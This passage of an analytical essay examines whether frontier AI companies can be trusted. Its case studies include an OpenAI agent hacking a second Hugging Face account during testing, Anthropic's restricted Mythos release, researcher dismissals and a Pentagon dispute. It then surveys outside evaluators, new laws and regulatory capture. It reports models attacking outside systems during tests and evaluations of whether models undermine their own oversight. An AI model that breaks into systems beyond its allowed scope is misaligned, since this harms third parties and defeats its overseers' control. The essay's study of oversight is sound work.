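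There are less flattering explanations. Customers don't want a deceptive model either. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure by then. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. When the attack became public, OpenAI had been seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). A second accident would have harmed the company far more than the first.

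The cancellation shows that OpenAI can hold back a model it has announced, but not that it would have done so a year earlier. When few outsiders were watching, its executives reportedly put the schedule first. They became more cautious after an accident brought investigators and bad publicity, which suggests that outside pressure mattered a good deal.

Some people saw even OpenAI's disclosure of the attack as marketing, since it advertised how capable the company's models had become. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But the title of an article by Holmes, Drew and Efrati, *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees*, suggests genuine alarm inside the company. OpenAI could have been alarmed and still used the disclosure to promote itself. The disclosure also wasn't entirely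 voluntary, because Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

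Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, and promised $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

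The $100 million overstates that part of the cost, because it is based on the price customers would pay for the free use, and Anthropic presumably spends less than that to run the model. Anthropic probably gave up more in lost sales to everybody else, but only for a short time. On 9 June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It had already said in April that wide release was its eventual goal, once it had better safeguards.

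Few outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about the model when it made them, because few had access to it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden". Simon Willison, an independent software developer, disagreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found it a step up from earlier ones.

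Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the fullest review of the public evidence. It separated the skill of finding a flaw in a program from the skill of exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to break in.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had argued that the two models were about equal had relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests too easy to tell the models apart.

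The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But the project had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that defenders would have to repair flaws much faster if everyone had those abilities.

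Anthropic was therefore probably right about the danger, but it also benefited from saying so. A model too dangerous to sell makes its developer look like the leader, which helps a company about to offer shares to the public. The partners were also valuable customers. Once their free use ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, in which case the restriction cost the company less than it seemed to.

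A desire for publicity explains the announcement better than the restriction, because Anthropic could have publicized the same test results while selling the model to everyone. The restriction is decent evidence that the company will give up some money for safety, though two months of sales is a modest amount for a company that was growing so fast. The restriction could also only delay wide access to models this capable. If the model was seven months ahead of the trend, ordinary progress would bring other models to the same level fairly soon.

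Anthropic had discussed Mythos Preview with American officials, but it presented the April restriction as its own decision. Later, the US government itself asked for limits. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reported one such request in June 2026. A company that agrees to a government's request for a delay may only be avoiding trouble, so its agreement is much weaker evidence of motive than a voluntary restriction.

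### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Safety staff can find problems that outsiders can't see, but this helps only if they feel able to report them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays press reports from early October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. OpenAI confirmed this on 9 October. The Associated Press covered both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

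OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged its staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

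Both accounts are plausible. An AI company has real secrets, and a rule against sharing them would be useless if safety researchers could ignore it whenever they thought best. But information about a model's faults is often sensitive too, so a broad confidentiality rule lets a company punish a useful warning as a leak. To judge between the two accounts, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety.

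To keep the researchers, OpenAI would have had to tolerate some risk to its secrets or settle for a lighter penalty, such as a warning. Dismissing them also had a downside, because the company lost three specialists only months after an accident that more attention to safety might have prevented. The decision therefore isn't good evidence that OpenAI was trying to save money. It could mean that the breach was serious, or that managers cared more about controlling information than about keeping the researchers.

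Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Employees who believe OpenAI's account will conclude that they should ask permission first, and those who believe the researchers may conclude that they should say nothing.

David Robinson's resignation at about the same time is easier to interpret, because he gave his reasons in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between his departure and the dismissals. Robinson said he had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. He argued that OpenAI looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He gave up a senior job to say this, which makes his sincerity more credible, but he could still be wrong about the company.

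### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

AI companies used to keep further away from military work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract. OpenAI's rules banned "military and warfare" uses until the company removed those words in January 2024. Anthropic began making exceptions for some government intelligence work that June, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

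By July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Companies that dropped their bans on military use usually said that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves. Many thoughtful people agree, so dropping a ban was not necessarily a moral failure. But the bans had been easy to keep while the armed forces had little use for the companies' products, and none lasted long once demand became serious.

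Anthropic would not let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the department insisted on contracts that allowed any lawful use. The department said it did not want to do either of these things, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree and threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, which would stop defence contractors from using its products in their military work. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies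 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

The contract itself was a small loss, since even its full $200 million was under 2% of the roughly $14 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning. The designation was much more dangerous because it could also drive away private customers that did business with the government. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had a strong incentive to make its losses look large in court, but it had known about the threat before it refused.

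Anthropic avoided the worst outcome, and its revenue kept growing. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, although an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a separate designation. The refusal may have won Anthropic customers, since its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. This supports a more cynical reading, in which Anthropic was protecting its reputation as the responsible AI company, but in February it faced an explicit government threat and could not be sure the public would reward it.

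The dispute is probably the best evidence of motive in any of these cases, because Anthropic accepted a large, foreseeable risk instead of signing. But the evidence covers only a narrow set of principles. Anthropic was willing to do a great deal of other military work, and in the same month it weakened its promise to pause dangerous development. Its firmness about surveillance therefore doesn't show that it will be as firm about the risks of its own next model.

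Anthropic's refusal also did little to limit what the department could buy. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. Sam Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, but critics objected that it allowed any lawful use and so relied heavily on existing law. OpenAI added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance a few days later.

### Which condition failed

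The cases differ in whether competence, motive or outside constraint was missing.

| Case | Competence | Motive | Outside constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack | Failed | Doubtful, if the employees' account is right | Weak until the attack became public |
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview | Sound | Good, with some commercial benefit | Little, as the company decided for itself |
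| OpenAI's dismissals | Not the main issue | Disputed | Possibly weakened, if staff now say less to evaluators |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department | Not the main issue | Good on two specific limits | The government pushed against the limits |

OpenAI's clearest failure before July was one of competence, as the company has largely admitted. It had a suitable monitoring system but did not use it where it was needed, and its staff did not pass on what they had seen. Other companies were not obviously better. According to 杨, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. Better motives would have helped, since executives who cared less about the schedule might have listened to the two employees. But a well-meaning company with the same monitoring gaps could have had the same accident.

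Motive is harder to judge. Anthropic did better than OpenAI in these cases, but the cases weren't equal tests. Anthropic had to decide whom to sell to, while OpenAI had to decide whether to slow down its testing. A fair comparison would require knowing whether Anthropic's executives had ever received a similar email and how they replied.

Outside constraint was missing or unreliable in all four cases. Nobody outside OpenAI could make it monitor its tests before the attack, and nobody could have made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview if it had preferred to sell it. The dismissed researchers worked for the company they were meant to scrutinise. In the Defense Department dispute, the government was a customer that wanted fewer restraints, though it is usually discussed as the body that would restrain AI companies. A law against the uses that Anthropic refused would also have bound its competitors,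 so the department could not have avoided it by changing suppliers.

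## Outside checks on AI companies and company influence over them

If outsiders could inspect an AI company and make it fix the problems they found, the public would have much less need to know its executives' motives. Most people don't know whether their bank's managers are honest, but they use the bank anyway, partly because examiners can read its books and the government can close it.

How well a check like this can stand in for trust depends on who does the checking, who pays them, what they may see and publish, and who must act on the result. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault. There is an 80% chance that an outside evaluator gets access to the system where the fault would show, a 70% chance that she then finds it, and a 50% chance that the company then fixes it. The check works 28% of the time. Complete access would raise that only to 35%, but a rule that made companies fix 90% of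 the faults they heard about would raise it to 50%. (The figures are invented.)

AI companies currently hold the data, logs and models that an evaluator needs, so they largely decide what to assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Companies also do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the companies had done 68% of them themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly across developers, and some had funding from the developers they helped to evaluate.

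### What companies do with outside findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure whether companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

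The researchers judged that 179 findings involved a significant risk, and looked for a public response to each. They counted a response only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that the study counted as having no response, because a company that fixed a fault without saying who found it would fall into that group. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, since crediting the evaluator means admitting the fault. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't verify companies' responses than that the companies did nothing. But if nobody can see a repair, it gives the public little reason to rely on the company.

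Governments did little better. The researchers found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Other industries have rules for responding to safety findings. When the US National Transportation Safety Board recommends a safety measure to the Transportation Department, the department has 90 days to reply and must explain any refusal. An AI company can leave an evaluator's finding unanswered indefinitely. Casper and his colleagues want formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. Even just requiring companies to reply would take little effort, and the replies would show which findings they had rejected and which problems they had quietly fixed.

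### METR's access to Anthropic

Evaluators' terms have improved a lot since 2023, when METR ran early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. METR then worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and no formal assurance that they would affect a release. It asked people not to call this work an audit, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. On 15 October the company announced that it had started with a team from METR (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The team's six members use company equipment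 and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026)), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

A dispute over how fast Anthropic's research is moving shows what an evaluator with access can add. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and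 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out how close the private estimate was to two.

METR then concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. With much less confidence, METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in the research.

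Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason is decent, because a guide to faster AI research could make the race worse. But readers have to trust METR's account of how it got from the evidence to its conclusion. Trusting METR is better than trusting Anthropic, because METR doesn't profit from a reassuring answer, but it makes METR's independence very important.

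Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. A possible compromise is to let a second evaluator or a government institute read the full report in confidence and check METR's reasoning.

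### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman answered Amodei's pledge on 12 September by also promising evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), on narrower terms than Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
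| Subject | Safety commitments, incidents, training and finished models | Apollo: whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Transluce: whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation |
| Staff and length | Six people; Amodei promised continuing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Company's say over reports | No veto; can require redactions | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

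No evaluator at either company can stop a release. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that the company needs time to fix. A delay that hid a finding until after the model's release would be more worrying.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had picked credible assessors and deserved some credit for doing this voluntarily, but had plainly not kept Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting the September accord with the White House, which calls only for an outside auditor.

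In early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the scope of Apollo's access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against their users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right may be more valuable than another month on site. Without it, readers could not tell whether a report listed no problems because the evaluators found none or because they had not been able to look.

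Both arrangements still go beyond normal practice. Most outside evaluators have never had access to a developer's live internal systems (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that many evaluators get a restricted version of a model, little background information and not much time.

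### How independent the evaluators are

METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individuals, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. In this respect it is more independent than an ordinary accounting firm, which is paid by the companies it audits.

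METR depends on companies in other ways too, since they give it large amounts of free model use, for engineering as well as testing, and decide whether to give it access. METR lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anybody can download. Every listed report on a leading American model therefore needed the company's cooperation, and METR will need that cooperation for future reports.

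In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

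The last point is the most serious. A bank can't turn its examiner away, and the examiner's agency can penalise the bank for what she finds. METR has neither protection. The social ties also matter, but they are hard to avoid while so few people understand these systems and many of those who do have worked at the companies. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest declarations and cooling-off periods, which should help a little.

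Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. The evaluators it has named include Accenture, a consultancy with a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is big enough to survive losing that work, but it would presumably prefer not to publish a report that frightened its clients.

Evaluators may also have reasons to exaggerate. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that alarming results attract journalists and donors, which pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests of what models can do. He would separate the firms that run tests from the groups that campaign for more testing. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, written from the perspective of the campaign group ControlAI, argues by contrast that evaluations shift the burden of proof onto critics, who must show that a model is dangerous when the company ought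 to show that it is safe.

Independence is also not enough if the tests are poor. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the science itself. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. (Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

### What binding law adds

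Laws can require AI companies to do things that outside evaluators can only request. Four laws now cover frontier developers, although two do not take effect until 2027.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
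| New York's RAISE Act | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

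The California and New York laws apply mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European rules apply to every general-purpose model sold in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful. A model is presumed to be in that group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and only its attorney general can bring a case. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.2 billion. If delaying a model for safety would cost $1 billion, a $1 million fine alone would hardly affect the decision, but a $1.2 billion fine could reverse it. The European Commission can also order a company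 to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that none of the three state laws provides.

The state laws rely heavily on rules that companies write for themselves, so whether a company has broken the law can depend on how its own rules are interpreted. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI admitted that the framework was ambiguous but said it required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

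An Illinois statute requires frontier AI developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called these audits the first that any state has required of frontier developers. Each company chooses its own auditor and, as with the chemical industry's audits, could pass by faithfully following weak rules.

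The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes further and calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most powerful models. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. Meta refused to sign the Code, but it still has to obey the Act.

These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The biggest recent action by American states, on a different subject, came in October 2026, when eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits may make OpenAI more careful about its users, but they do little to make it test unreleased models for hacking or deception.

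Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None would override stronger state laws.

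### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before an inspector could. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also let staff report anonymously inside the company. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

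California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not mention private evaluators such as METR, so it may not protect an employee who takes the same concern to one. This gap matters after OpenAI's dispute with three dismissed researchers over their handling of sensitive information. If companies and governments want evaluators to do a regulator's work, the law could protect staff who speak to an evaluator their employer has appointed, while still letting companies punish someone who passed secrets to a rival.

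### Regulatory capture

The main objection to relying on law is that companies may shape the law to suit themselves. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this could happen. The experts feared that regulatory capture would leave AI unregulated, weakly regulated, or subject to rules that favoured some goals over others. The table lists the channels of influence they mentioned most.

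| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and arguing for particular rules | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research that officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials can find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
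| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

These numbers reflect what worried 17 people, not how often each practice occurs. But the list is useful because most of it involves no bribery or rule-breaking. Information management, for example, could include refusing to give a parliamentary committee the evidence behind a report, even when the company has a respectable reason.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, political donations, and officials leaving government to work for AI companies. They then searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common types were attempts to influence how people think about AI, and evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws, such as those on privacy and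 copyright. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation.

The study shows that many kinds of influence exist. One example is Cédric O, a former French minister responsible for digital affairs, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. The study can't show how much influence companies have, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure. They chose articles about four events, the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, when lobbying and press coverage of it were likely to be at their highest. Articles from a quieter month might have contained far fewer instances of influence.

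A count of instances also doesn't separate successful attempts at influence from failed ones. A news story about a company demanding an exemption counts even if the legislature refuses. The count can also miss cases where officials drop a rule because they expect companies to object, since there may be no story about it. And someone who argues that a rule would stifle innovation could be right, in which case persuading an official is ordinary politics.

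To measure the effect of lobbying on legislation, researchers would have to compare what companies asked for with how the law changed. New York's RAISE Act is a possible case. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies had lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. She also wanted the law to resemble California's, so lobbying may not have been the only reason for the cuts. Even so, they are better evidence of company influence on the law than news reports of meetings are.

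### Companies on both sides

AI companies don't all want the same regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic endorsed its milder successor, SB 53. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER bill by September 2026. Amodei has since published five principles for safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

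Company support for regulation is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose to back a bill with no binding federal standards, which fits the suspicion that companies prefer weak rules, though OpenAI may also have thought the bill could pass. A limit on self-improving AI would restrict Anthropic's own plans, so Anthropic would give up more by supporting it, but the limit would also restrict Anthropic's rivals.

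People and companies in the AI industry backed opposing groups in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned for light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safety rules. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

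This is evidence against the bleakest view of capture, that the side with industry money always wins. But it doesn't show that company money has no effect, because some of the winners' money also came from an AI company. According to Transformer, AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the groups' results may be due more to which candidates they picked than to their spending. Companies can also gain influence outside elections, as Mark Zuckerberg's reported part in drafting the White House accord suggests.

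### Whether governments would do better

Defenders of self-regulation reply that governments have bad incentives too. Politicians want growth before the next election, and they want their country's companies to stay ahead of China's. Defence departments buy AI and may want fewer restrictions on it, as Anthropic found. The Belfer Center's figures partly support this argument, since governments rarely took binding action on evaluators' findings, even public ones.

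Regulators' faults don't justify leaving companies to check themselves, because regulators have mostly different incentives. A regulator doesn't lose customers when a model is late. It may well be too cautious, since the public will blame it for an accident but seldom for delaying a useful product by a year. Too much caution is a real drawback, and a reason to give regulators deadlines and let companies appeal.

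The complaint about expertise is fair today, but governments can address it. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical knowledge in government and finding independent funding for AI research. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself. The European AI Office has less in-house capacity for the hardest questions and pays METR for technical advice on loss of control. This is sensible, but it means the companies' regulator is taking advice from an organisation that needs those companies' permission to see inside them.

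Expertise matters mainly because it lets a government find problems for itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company misses 30% of dangerous faults and a regulator would miss half. If they make their mistakes independently, only 15% of the faults would escape both. But if the regulator sees only the problems the company reports, it can't catch any the company missed, and 30% would still escape. A government that wants an independent check needs its own testers and its own access, and it has to pay those testers enough to turn down the companies' offers.
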